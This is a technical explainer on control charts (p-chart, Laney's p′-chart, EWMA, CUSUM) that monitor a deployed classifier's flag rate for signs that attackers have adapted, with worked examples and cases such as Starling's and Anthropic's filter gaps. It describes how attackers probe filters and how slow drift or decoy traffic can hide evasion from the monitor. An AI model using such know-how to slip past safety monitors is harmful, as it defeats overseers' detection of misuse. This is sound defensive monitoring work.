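# Control charts for detecting when adversaries have adapted to a deployed classifier

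## How can a deployed filter fail without anyone noticing?

A control chart is a graph that engineers use to tell whether a repeated measurement has changed or is only varying as usual. The method comes from factory inspection, where the measurement might be the share of defective parts in a day's output. The chart can also monitor an automated filter, such as one that blocks spam, fraudulent payments or dangerous requests to a language model. The obvious quantity to plot is the share of traffic that the filter flags each day. But attackers change their attacks until some get through. The filter handles a missed attack exactly as it handles harmless traffic, so no error appears anywhere.

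Starling, a British app-based bank with about 3.6 million customers in 2023, ran a failing sanctions filter for years. The filter automatically screened customers against the Consolidated List, the UK government's register of people and entities under financial sanctions. In January 2023, the bank's compliance and risk staff reviewed the system and found that it had produced no sanctions alert for any individual customer since 1 July 2022. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a misconfiguration dating from July 2017 had left the system checking customers against only 39 of the 3,088 names on the list. At least one sanctioned customer had opened an account. The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for this and other failings. After the bank repaired the system, rescreening its 3.5 million current customers produced about 48,000 alerts.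 Starling had not tracked alert volumes or trends, and its remedial plan included starting to track them.

No adversary caused that failure, and it was not entirely hidden, because the FCA had told Starling in March 2021 that the bank was screening only against people with known links to the UK. Seven months without a single alert is also about the easiest signal for a chart to detect.

The AI company Anthropic disclosed a comparable gap in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the logging along with the blocking, so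 there were no flag counts to check. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same figures and adds that Anthropic found the gap only after publishing its previous risk report in February. The company then had another model review the human side of every exchange. That model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This failure also came from a setting. A failure caused by an attacker who has adapted is harder to spot, because the filter keeps running and flags still come in.

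### Flags and misses

A classifier scores each item, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that more closely resemble the attacks in its training data. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags every item that scores above it. The service may then block a flagged item, delay it or send it to a human reviewer, while all other items pass. Flagging a benign item is a false positive, and passing an attack is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

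Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 items a day, of which 2,000 are attacks. Its filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the benign items. A day's traffic then divides like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Benign items | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| All items | 6,790 | 993,210 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate is the share of all items that the filter flags (here 0.679%), and the flag count is the number of items it flags (6,790). Attack prevalence is the share of all items that are attacks (0.2%). The detection rate, also known as recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags (90%). The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the filter flags (0.5%). The 0.5% is invented but plausible. An earlier generation of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check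 a language model's prompts and answers, had a false-positive rate of 0.38% on production traffic, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*.

The flag rate is the only one of these quantities that the operator can read directly from the system. Reviewers can check the flagged items to separate the 1,800 real attacks from the 4,990 false positives. But calculating the detection rate or the prevalence also requires knowing how many attacks are among the 993,210 passed items, and those attacks are not labeled.

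Suppose the attackers find a new wording and the detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. The filter now misses 800 attacks a day instead of 200, but the total traffic it passes grows by only 0.06%. No requests fail, and users whose legitimate items are blocked complain as often as before. Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter gets right, falls from 99.48% to 99.42%. Attacks are so rare that accuracy would give almost no warning even if someone could measure it every day.

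Usually nobody can measure a deployed filter's accuracy directly. That takes labels, meaning verdicts on whether each item really was an attack, and labels for passed traffic come late or never. Reviewers mostly look at what the filter flagged, and users appeal when it blocks something legitimate, but an attack that passes usually goes unlabeled unless someone else reports it. A cardholder may dispute a fraudulent payment weeks afterwards. A person who receives spam may report it or just delete it, and someone who has coaxed dangerous instructions out of a language model has good reason not to report it. An operator can have staff read a sample of passed traffic, but in the example only about one passed item in 5,000 is an attack, so they would have to read about 5,000 items, on average, to find one.

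*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes the same problem for filters on language models. Operators assume that future inputs will resemble the ones on which they calibrated the classifier. If that assumption fails and accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, they get no error signal until labels arrive, and periodic offline evaluation may not find the drop for days or weeks.

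### Ordinary drift and adversarial drift

Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the data a classifier receives. Most drift has nothing to do with the filter. For example, users pick up new slang, or a service opens in another country and starts receiving messages in a language the classifier has rarely processed. Such changes may or may not make the classifier less accurate. When a classifier takes another model's internal representations as input, those representations can also shift. Leong cites work on safety classifiers of this kind in which small shifts caused accuracy to collapse while the classifiers' confidence stayed high.

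Adversarial drift occurs when attackers change their attacks to evade a deployed classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, distinguish it from other drift by three features. First, only the malicious class changes. Second, the change depends on the deployed classifier, because the adversary learns about the classifier before trying to evade it. Third, the change is meant to lower the classifier's performance, and they do not count a change as relevant if performance does not drop.

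In the running example, the first of these features limits the change to 2,000 items in a million. Benign traffic stays the same, so any average over all traffic, such as message length or the mix of languages, barely changes.

The drift depends on the classifier because attackers adapt by probing it. Sethi and Kantardzic simulate an attacker with no inside knowledge and only the access that any client has. The attacker starts from a single sample, submits variations on it, keeps the ones that the filter passes, and then generates a large batch of attacks by blending and slightly altering those. Probing a different classifier would have led to different attacks. The designer can therefore influence which drifts are possible, and Sethi and Kantardzic's system, Predict-Detect, uses this to plan for evasion before deployment.

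Requiring a drop in performance distinguishes adaptation from growth in the number of attacks. If the attackers in the example sent 4,000 attacks of the old kind a day instead of 2,000, prevalence and misses would both double. The filter would still catch 90% of the attacks, so this would not count as adaptation.

The definition of adaptation does not clearly cover an attacker who copies a trick that worked against another company's filter. Such an attacker changes the attacks, and may well lower the detection rate, without having studied this classifier. The operator suffers the same damage, and probably could not tell from the traffic alone whether the attacker copied the trick or worked it out by probing.

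Sethi and Kantardzic find the usual drift detectors poorly suited to the job. Detectors that track a classifier's performance need a steady supply of labels, which cost too much and take too long to get. Those that track the features of unlabelled data react to any change, harmful or not, and the false alarms waste labelling effort and reduce trust in the monitor. Most detectors of either kind also treat drift as independent of the classifier. The flag rate is somewhat attractive by comparison because it needs no labels, the filter already produces it, and it depends on the classifier's own decisions, so it doesn't move when traffic changes in ways that leave those decisions the same.

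### Statistical process control

Statistical process control means judging a repeated process by its own past variation. Walter Shewhart, an engineer in the Bell telephone system, proposed the control chart in a short memorandum in May 1924. The company wanted fewer failures in its amplifiers and other equipment buried underground, where repairs were expensive. Its engineers had also learned that adjusting a manufacturing process after every bad result made the output more variable and worse. An operator who retrains a filter or moves its threshold after every odd day runs a similar risk.

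Shewhart distinguished two sources of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that act on a process all the time and together produce a steady scatter. A special cause is something that was not there before. The flag count in the example would vary from day to day through common causes alone, because different people send different things. A new evasion technique is a special cause, but so is a software release, a broken log or a holiday. An alarm on the chart is evidence of a special cause, and a person then has to find out which one.

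Control charting has two phases. In the first, an analyst takes past data, removes the periods with a known special cause, and uses the rest to estimate a baseline, which consists of the expected value and the normal variation. The analyst then draws limits around the expected value, most often three standard deviations to either side (the standard deviation measures how far values spread around their mean). In the second phase, the analyst plots the value for each new period, and a value outside the limits raises an alarm.

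A chart of this kind measures departure from a baseline, so it can miss a filter that was already failing when the baseline was set. Starling's filter had been misconfigured for more than five years when staff found the problem. A chart of its alerts might have shown that they stopped in July 2022, if some had still been coming in until then, but a baseline from any time after July 2017 would have made the badly impaired filter look normal. Anthropic's contractor traffic had gone unfiltered since the company first deployed models with those safeguards, so a chart of that traffic would have shown no drop.

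The analyst also has to choose how wide to set the limits. Wider limits cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a change. Statisticians measure both effects with the average run length, the mean number of periods until the chart alarms. It should be long while nothing has changed, because any alarm then is false, and short after a change, when it measures the delay in detection.

If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, a value from an unchanged process falls outside three standard deviations with probability 0.0027, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 days on average. If the mean then shifts by one standard deviation, the chance of an alarm on any given day rises only to about 0.023, and the average delay before detection is 44 days. Setting the limits at two standard deviations cuts the delay to about 6 days, but false alarms then occur every 22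 days on average. Charts that accumulate evidence over several periods are better at detecting small, lasting shifts, but they face the same trade-off between delay and false alarms.

Even with an average run length of 370, a false alarm can come early, because individual runs vary widely around the mean. On a daily chart, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 days is about 24%. An average of 370 periods is about a year on a daily chart but only about 15 days on an hourly one. The risk of false alarms has to be weighed against the harm from delay. In the example, each day that the drop to 60% detection goes unnoticed lets through 600 more attacks than usual.

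These run lengths rest on assumptions that a steady production line can come close to meeting:

- The baseline is stable. Unless a special cause appears, the expected flag rate stays where it was in the first phase. A service with a weekly rhythm or a growing user base breaks this with no attacker involved.
- The periods are independent, so that a high count today gives no information about tomorrow's. A spam campaign that lasts a week produces a run of high days.
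- The variation is known. If one sender can submit 10,000 near-identical messages in an afternoon, the flag count swings more than it would with independent items, and limits that an analyst calculates for independent items are too narrow.
- The cause of the change does not react to the chart. A machine part wears out at the same rate whether or not anyone is plotting its output. An attacker can go slowly enough to stay inside the limits, or send decoys that keep the flag count up. Sethi and Kantardzic warn that adversaries try to learn how the detection system behaves and to hide their trail from it, so the drift detector itself becomes something to evade.

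## What does the flag rate say about the attacks that get through?

Every flag is either a caught attack or a false positive. The flag rate is therefore the sum of two products:

flag rate = attack prevalence × detection rate + (1 − attack prevalence) × false-positive rate

The flag rate is f = pd + (1 − p)a, where p is attack prevalence, d is the detection rate and a is the false-positive rate. In the running example, f = 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.005 = 0.00679, or 6,790 flags per million items.

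Epidemiologists use the same identity for medical tests, where f is the share of people who test positive and the detection rate is called sensitivity. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the equation has three unknowns while the test results supply only one number. Statisticians call such unknowns non-identifiable, because different values would produce the same data. An operator who counted flags over a billion items would know f very precisely but still be unable to work out p, d or a.

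For example, a service that receives no attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.679% could produce 6,790 flags a day. So could a service that receives 10,000 attacks a day, catches 18.4% of them and misses 8,160. A flat flag rate is evidence that the filter is working only if the operator has another reason to think that the prevalence of attacks and the false-positive rate have not changed.

### Three changes to the example

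The table shows the usual day and three changes to the attacks, with the total held at 1,000,000 items and the false-positive rate at 0.5%.

| | Attacks | Detection rate | Caught attacks | False positives | Flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual day | 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 | 4,990 | 6,790 | 200 |
| (a) Half of the caught attacks now evade | 2,000 | 45% | 900 | 4,990 | 5,890 | 1,100 |
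| (b) The same evasion, and attack volume doubles | 4,000 | 45% | 1,800 | 4,980 | 6,780 | 2,200 |
| (c) Half of the attackers give up | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 4,995 | 5,895 | 100 |

Evasion alone lowers the flag count by 900, or 13%. If items are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of only about 80, so a chart should detect this drop quickly when traffic is steady.

When the volume of attacks also doubles, the fall in flags almost disappears. The filter catches 45% of 4,000 attacks, the same 1,800 as before. The 2,000 extra attacks replace benign items, which removes ten false positives. The flag count drops by ten, far too few for any chart to detect, while misses rise from 200 to 2,200.

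The changes cancel exactly only because the example uses round numbers, but a rough cancellation would hide the drop in detection nearly as well. If attack volume rose by 80% instead of 100%, the flag count would still fall by less than 3%. Writing the identity as f = a + p(d − a) shows that the flag rate stays flat whenever prevalence rises enough to offset the lost detection. The two changes could also quite plausibly happen together, since a trick that works gives attackers a reason to send more.

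If half of the attackers give up instead, the operator gets 5,895 flags, five more than under evasion alone. The chart looks the same, but misses fall to 100 instead of rising. Having staff review the flags would not distinguish the two cases, because in both they would find 900 real attacks and roughly 5,000 false positives.

Attackers do sometimes leave in large numbers. In December 2023 Microsoft took legal action to seize the websites of a group it calls Storm-1152, which had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* reports that sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60%, close to the share of sign-ups that the company or its partners later identified as abusive. Microsoft knew why traffic had fallen because its own action had caused the fall. The drop in total sign-ups was also evidence that attackers had left, since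 attackers who had found a way past the defences would still have been signing up. Total traffic is a useful check only when attacks make up a large share of it. In the running example, it would fall by just 0.1% if half the attackers left. Storm-1152 later returned with a new site and different tactics, and Microsoft filed a second suit in July 2024.

Meta publishes how many items it acts on but warns that this count doesn't measure how well it finds violations. *Content actioned* (2024) gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. The count jumps when Meta removes the posts, mostly because the attack was crude and easy to detect. When the attack ends, the count may drop sharply even if detection is improving. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* tells readers to expect the number of fake accounts it acts on to vary, because the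 company cannot predict when adversaries will create them.

### Replacement and addition

Whether adaptation lowers the flag rate depends largely on where the evasive attacks come from. In a replacement, known attackers switch to a new method, so the filter passes attacks it used to flag and the flag count falls. This happens, for example, when half of the caught attacks start to evade.

In an addition, a new campaign arrives while the old attacks continue. Suppose 1,000 new attacks a day replace 1,000 benign items, and they are disguised so well that the filter flags them at the same rate as benign items, 0.5%. The filter still catches 1,800 of the old attacks. It also flags 5 of the new ones and 4,985 benign items, for a total of 6,790 flags, the usual number. Misses rise from 200 to 1,195. With 10,000 new attacks a day, the filter would still raise 6,790 flags but would miss 10,150 attacks.

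Referring to this kind of harm, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) write in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that a classifier's block rate misses the attacks that get through, because they appear as passed traffic. This is true of additions but too strong for replacements, which lower the number of blocks.

A new campaign with a weaker disguise raises the flag count. If the filter catches 10% of the 1,000 new attacks, it flags 95 more items than usual and misses 900 more attacks. An operator who sees the rise might correctly conclude that the filter is catching more, but the flag count doesn't show the additional misses.

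Often, some of the old attackers switch to the new method, others don't, and newcomers copy it. The flag rate reflects the net effect, and only attacks that the filter used to catch can lower it.

### How false positives dilute the signal

On the usual day, 1,800 of the 6,790 flags are real attacks, so the filter's precision is 26.5%. If the detection rate falls by some fraction while everything else stays the same, the flag rate falls by that fraction multiplied by the precision. Halving the detection rate therefore lowers the flag rate by 13%. Even if every attack became indistinguishable from benign traffic, the filter would produce 5,000 flags a day, 26% below the usual number.

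The signal is weaker when attacks are rarer. With 200 attacks a day instead of 2,000, the filter would catch 180 of them among 5,179 flags, a precision of 3.5%. Losing half of those catches would lower the flag count by 90, or 1.7%, which is not much more than the normal day-to-day scatter. The signal is probably this weak or weaker for filters against the most dangerous requests, since hardly anyone sends them.

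Small changes in the false-positive rate also have a large effect, because that rate applies to 998,000 items while the detection rate applies to 2,000. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.50% to 0.59%, the roughly 900 extra flags would conceal the loss of half the catches. A new product feature, a popular news story or a software fault could cause such a rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. A doubling in the running example would add 4,990 flags, over five times as many as the evasion removes.

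An operator can remove most of this dilution by having staff review the flags and charting only the confirmed attacks. Evasion then appears as a fall from 1,800 confirmed attacks to 900. Staff would have to review up to 6,790 flags a day, though a random sample would give a rougher figure. The chart still misses evasion when attack volume rises with it, because the confirmed count stays at 1,800. A fall in the count could also mean that attackers have left rather than evaded the filter.

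### Probing before an evasion

Attackers usually have to search for a method that works, and the search can change the flag rate before any damage is done. Suppose attackers probe the filter as Sethi and Kantardzic's simulated attacker does, sending 500 variations a day on top of the usual attacks, and the filter flags 400 of the variations. The flag count rises by about 6%, to nearly 7,190. Once the attackers switch to a variation that works, the count falls to 5,890.

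Microsoft's account-fraud team noticed a growing number of bots trying to defeat the puzzles that protect the company's sign-up page, which helped prompt the investigation of Storm-1152. These attempts were attacks as well as a way for the attackers to learn, so the case only loosely supports using a rise in flags as an early warning of evasion.

A crude campaign also produces a rise and then a fall in flags when it starts and ends, as in Meta's example of the 10 million posts. And plenty of probing would never show up in the flag rate. An attacker who needs only 30 attempts adds at most 30 flags to 6,790, and one who can practise on a copy of the filter adds none. A rise is a good reason to check what the newly flagged items have in common, especially if many are close variations on each other, but the absence of a rise is little evidence that nobody is probing.

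### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a way of turning the share of positive tests into an estimate of how many people are ill. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by solving the identity for prevalence. In the notation used here, the result is

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would occur if every item were benign. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for attacks the filter misses. On the usual day this gives (0.00679 − 0.005) / (0.9 − 0.005) = 0.002, the correct prevalence.

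The formula needs both error rates as inputs. An operator who goes on using the original 90% after attackers have adapted gets these results:

| | Estimated attacks | True attacks | Estimated misses | True misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Half of the caught attacks now evade | 994 | 2,000 | 99 | 1,100 |
| (b) The same evasion, and attack volume doubles | 1,989 | 4,000 | 199 | 2,200 |
| (c) Half of the attackers give up | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

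The correction gives exactly the right estimate when attackers give up, but it gives almost the same estimate when they evade the classifier. In that case, the operator concludes that attacks have halved on the day that misses increased more than fivefold.

Machine-learning researchers call the same method adjusted classify and count. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) explains that, given accurate error rates, the method recovers the true prevalence under prior probability shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines this as a shift in which the shares of the classes change while the items within each class look the same as before. That definition covers attackers leaving but not attackers adapting, because attackers who rewrite their attacks change what the attack class looks like.

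Researchers disagree somewhat about how far error rates measured in one setting apply in another. The disagreement concerns language models that grade other models' answers, where the same mathematics applies because the grader also makes two kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the grader's error rates from answers that people have labelled, and shows that the corrected score can stay unbiased when the new answers differ in distribution from the labelled ones. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that this holds when the grader's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it.

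Fiedler found that graders can fail this condition badly. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test for language models, two graders were each much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from one model than when they came from another. Applying a grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models could produce a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better. In epidemiology, Lewis and Torgerson similarly stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population in which it is measured. Neither case involves an opponent, whereas attackers look specifically for items on which the filter does worse than its measured error rates.

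The correction is delicate even when nobody adapts. Suppose the operator has n items of traffic and estimates d from k labelled attacks and a from r labelled benign items. Edwards and colleagues give a variance for the estimated prevalence that is equivalent to

[f(1 − f)/n + p²d(1 − d)/k + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/r] / (d − a)²

In the running example, with a million items, 1,000 labelled attacks and 10,000 labelled benign items, the standard error is about 790 attacks, and the true number is 2,000. Nearly all of that error comes from the last term, the uncertainty about the false-positive rate. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, again mainly because the false-positive rate is uncertain. The study that measured the test's errors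 included only 32 women without HIV.

Wrong inputs sometimes produce an impossible estimate. If the operator believed the false-positive rate was 0.7% when it was 0.5%, the formula would return minus 235 attacks. Lewis and Torgerson treat such a value as proof that the assumed error rates are wrong for the population. But the evasions in the table produce plausible estimates.

When d equals a, the filter flags attacks and benign items at the same rate, so the flag rate is the same whatever the prevalence, and the formula's denominator is zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a quality gate with this problem in their own company's product, an automated agent that takes food and drink orders. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, and no correction could have recovered the number of defects from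 that count of zero. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded rule. A language model that graded the conversations often detected such defects, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

### Extra measurements that would identify the detection rate

Labelled flags don't show how many attacks are in passed traffic, so the detection rate remains unknown. Medical researchers meet this problem when doctors send only the patients who test positive for a definitive examination, and *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* states that the true- and false-positive rates cannot then be estimated. A filter's false-positive rate can still be approximated, because attacks are so rare that dividing the false positives by all traffic gives 0.499% instead of 0.5%.

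Company statistics can have the same gap. Meta reports what share of the violating content it acted on was found before any user reported it, and calls this the proactive rate. For hate speech the rate had passed 97% by 2021, but Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) acknowledges that the rate does not show what the company is missing.

Reviewers can label an audit sample of passed traffic to estimate how many attacks were missed, and the detection rate can be calculated from that estimate. When evasion and doubled attack volume leave the flag count almost unchanged, the detection rate is 1,800 / (1,800 + 2,200) = 45%, and the share of attacks in passed traffic has risen from 0.02% to 0.22%. Meta takes random samples of what people view on Facebook and Instagram for much the same purpose. It calls the result prevalence, but the figure covers only violations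 that people saw, so it is closer to a measure of misses than to attack prevalence as defined here.

The other option is to run more filters. Lewis and Torgerson explain Hui and Walter's rules for identifying error rates without definitive labels. If three filters judge every item, there are eight possible patterns of flags and passes. The shares of the eight patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each filter. Two filters are enough if the operator has two streams of traffic with different prevalences and the filters' error rates are the same in both, which gives six independent shares for six unknowns.

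The counting works only if the filters make their mistakes independently, so that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. Lewis and Torgerson doubt this even for medical tests, which may share a biological basis. Independence is even less plausible for filters trained on the same examples. If a new wording defeats all three filters, they all classify the attacks that use it as benign, and the estimated detection rate covers only the attacks that at least one filter can still detect.

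## How do control charts detect a change in the flag rate?

When half of the caught attacks in the running example start to evade the filter, the flag count falls from 6,790 a day to 5,890. A control chart must distinguish this fall of 900 flags from normal variation in the count. A Shewhart chart uses each day's count alone, an EWMA chart uses a weighted average of recent days, and a CUSUM chart adds up shortfalls until they pass a threshold. The choice of chart matters a great deal when the fall is small, but for a fall this large it matters less than a realistic figure for normal variation.

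### The Shewhart p-chart

The p-chart is a Shewhart chart for a proportion, such as the share of defective parts in a batch or the share of items that a filter flags. Its limits come from the binomial distribution, which describes how many of n independent items receive a flag when each has the same chance f. The flag rate then has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)/n), and the limits are

f ± 3√(f(1 − f)/n)

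With f = 0.00679 and a million items, the standard deviation of the flag rate is 0.0000821, or 82 flags. The control limits are 6,544 and 7,036 flags. The evasion lowers the count to 11 standard deviations below its expected value, so the chart signals a change on the first day.

Evasion lowers the flag rate, so it shows up as a point below the chart's lower limit. A filter's chart therefore needs that limit most, although an engineer charting defective parts in a factory may omit it because a point below it means fewer defects than usual. The upper limit is also useful because a burst of probing or a jump in false positives would push the flag rate above it.

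### Overdispersion and Laney's chart

The figure of eleven standard deviations assumes that an item has the same chance of being flagged every day, so it can overstate the evidence for a change. News stories, product changes and the habits of a few heavy users raise the rate on some days and lower it on others. This causes overdispersion, meaning that the daily rates vary more than the chart's limits allow for. Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* describes the typical result, in which the limits sit close to the average and the points scatter far outside them. This happens most often when each point covers a very large number of items.

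As volume grows, the binomial variation shrinks relative to the number of flags, but variation from other causes doesn't. At 10,000 items a day, the filter in the example would raise about 68 flags, with a binomial standard deviation of 8.2, or 12%. A further 5% of variation from other causes would raise the standard deviation only to 8.9, too small an increase to notice. At a million items a day, the binomial part falls to 1.2%, and the 5% from other causes is much larger.

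Suppose the daily flag count has a total standard deviation of 5%, or about 340 flags, which an operator would estimate from past data. Limits from the binomial formula would be useless here, because about 47% of ordinary days would fall outside them.

Laney's remedy, the p′-chart, measures the extra variation instead of assuming that there is none. It takes three steps:

1. For each day in the baseline, subtract the average flag rate from that day's rate and divide by the binomial standard deviation for that day's volume. If the binomial assumption holds, the results have a standard deviation of 1.
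2. Take the absolute difference between each day's result and the next day's, average these differences and divide by 1.128. Two independent normal values differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average, so this gives an estimate of the actual standard deviation.
3. Multiply the binomial limits by that estimate.

In the running example, the multiplier is 340/82, or about 4.1, and the limits widen to 5,770 and 7,810 flags. If traffic were binomial, the multiplier would be close to 1 and the chart would be an ordinary p-chart.

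The multiplier can be large in real data. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a textbook chapter, lists 20 weeks of public figures from emergency departments in the UK's National Health Service. About 280,000 patients attended each week, and the share seen within four hours ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%. The binomial standard deviation of that share is 0.04 percentage points, so a p-chart puts 16 of the 20 weeks outside its limits. Laney's method widens the limits by a multiplier of nearly 11, which brings every week inside them.

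The p′-chart also widens its limits on days with fewer items, sometimes by too much. On a day with half the usual traffic, the limits become 41% wider, but if most of the variation comes from differences between days, as in the example, the true spread grows by only about 3%. An operator whose volume varies a lot would do better to estimate the between-day variation and the sampling variation separately.

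With realistic limits, the evasion lowers the count by 2.6 standard deviations instead of 11. An average day after the evasion has 5,890 flags, which is just above the lower limit of 5,770. Random variation takes the count below the limit on about 36% of days, so the average delay is 2.8 days. That is still quick, but smaller falls would take longer to detect.

### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, changes a little with each new count:

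new average = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × previous average

The average starts at the expected count. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the latest day's count. With λ = 0.2, today's count gets a weight of 0.2, yesterday's gets 0.16, and the count from the day before that gets 0.128. With λ = 1, the average equals today's count, and the chart becomes a Shewhart chart.

Averaging cancels some of the random variation, so the limits can be narrower. If the daily counts are independent and have standard deviation σ, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum approaches λ/(2 − λ). The limits after t days are

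expected count ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ])

where L is the width in standard deviations, usually close to 3. The term in square brackets matters only in the first couple of weeks, while the average still has little history behind it.

For λ = 0.2, the factor λ/(2 − λ) is 1/9, so the average's standard deviation is about 113 flags, a third of a single day's. Three-sigma limits therefore lie 340 flags either side of 6,790, compared with 1,020 on the Shewhart chart. However, the average takes time to reflect a change. If every day after the evasion has exactly 5,890 flags, the average has fallen by 180 after one day, 324 after two and 439 after three, so it crosses the lower limit of 6,450 on the third day.

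### The CUSUM chart

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. The simplest version would add up each day's deviation from the expected count. But such a sum wanders further and further from zero even when nothing has changed, as Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, points out. Page's chart avoids this by subtracting a fixed allowance every day and by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go negative:

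new lower sum = the larger of 0 and (previous lower sum + expected count − today's count − allowance)

The lower sum detects falls in the flag rate. A second, upper sum detects rises by using today's count minus the expected count, instead of the expected count minus today's. The two-sided chart alarms when either sum passes a threshold. Engineers usually state the allowance, k, and the threshold, h, in standard deviations. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which are 170 and 1,700 flags in the running example.

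On a normal day, the allowance reduces the lower sum towards zero. After the evasion, the average day is 900 flags short, so the sum grows by 730 a day. The table shows both charts over the first three days, again with exactly 5,890 flags each day.

| | Flag count | EWMA | Lower CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evasion | 6,790 | 6,790 | 0 |
| Day 1 | 5,890 | 6,610 | 730 |
| Day 2 | 5,890 | 6,466 | 1,460 |
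| Day 3 | 5,890 | 6,351 | 2,190 |
| Alarm when | below 5,770 | below 6,450 | above 1,700 |

In practice the counts vary, and either chart may alarm a day or two earlier or later.

The CUSUM also helps staff decide which days of passed traffic to check first, because the last day on which the sum was zero is an estimate of when the change began. Dividing the current sum by the number of days since then and adding back the allowance gives the size of the change. Here that is 2,190/3 + 170, which equals the fall of 900.

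### Detecting a small loss

Suppose the detection rate falls from 90% to 81%. The filter catches 1,620 attacks instead of 1,800, and the number it misses nearly doubles, from 200 to 380. The flag count falls by 180, or about half a standard deviation, which is too small a change to see on a plot of daily counts.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for all three charts. These run lengths apply when the values are independent and normally distributed and the analyst knows the baseline exactly. The second column converts each shift into flags for the running example.

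| Fall in standard deviations | Fall in flags | Shewhart, three-sigma limits | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0 | 370 days | 465 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 | 170 | 155 days | 40 days | 38 days |
| 1 | 340 | 44 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 680 | 6.3 days | 3.7 days | 4.0 days |
| 3 | 1,020 | 2.0 days | 2.4 days | 2.6 days |

The Shewhart chart takes about four times as long as the CUSUM to detect a fall of half a standard deviation, even though it raises more false alarms. At 180 additional misses a day, the classifier misses roughly 28,000 additional attacks before the Shewhart chart signals, compared with 7,000 before the CUSUM does. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster than the others at detecting a fall of three standard deviations, so many engineers run one beside a CUSUM. Running both adds their false alarms together.

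The EWMA and the CUSUM are almost interchangeable with these settings, so the choice is mostly a matter of taste. The EWMA is easier to explain to a colleague because it is in the same units as the flag count, while the CUSUM shows when the change began.

In the running example, evasion can lower the count by at most 1,790 flags, or 5.3 standard deviations. A much larger fall must have another cause, such as a fault in the filter or the logging, and any chart would show it at once.

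### Tuning the charts

An operator chooses the allowance k according to the size of change worth detecting. The best k for a shift of δ standard deviations is δ/2, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation, or 340 flags. The threshold h then sets the rate of false alarms. For an EWMA, a smaller λ suits smaller shifts, much like a smaller k. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 shortens the delay in detecting a shift of three standard deviations from 2.4 days to under 2, but lengthens the delay for a shift of half a standard deviation from 40 days to 58. It also makes false alarms more frequent, with one every 370 days instead of every 465.

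Watching only for falls allows a tighter threshold. Bourazas gives the rule for combining the two sides of a CUSUM:

1/(two-sided run length) = 1/(upper run length) + 1/(lower run length)

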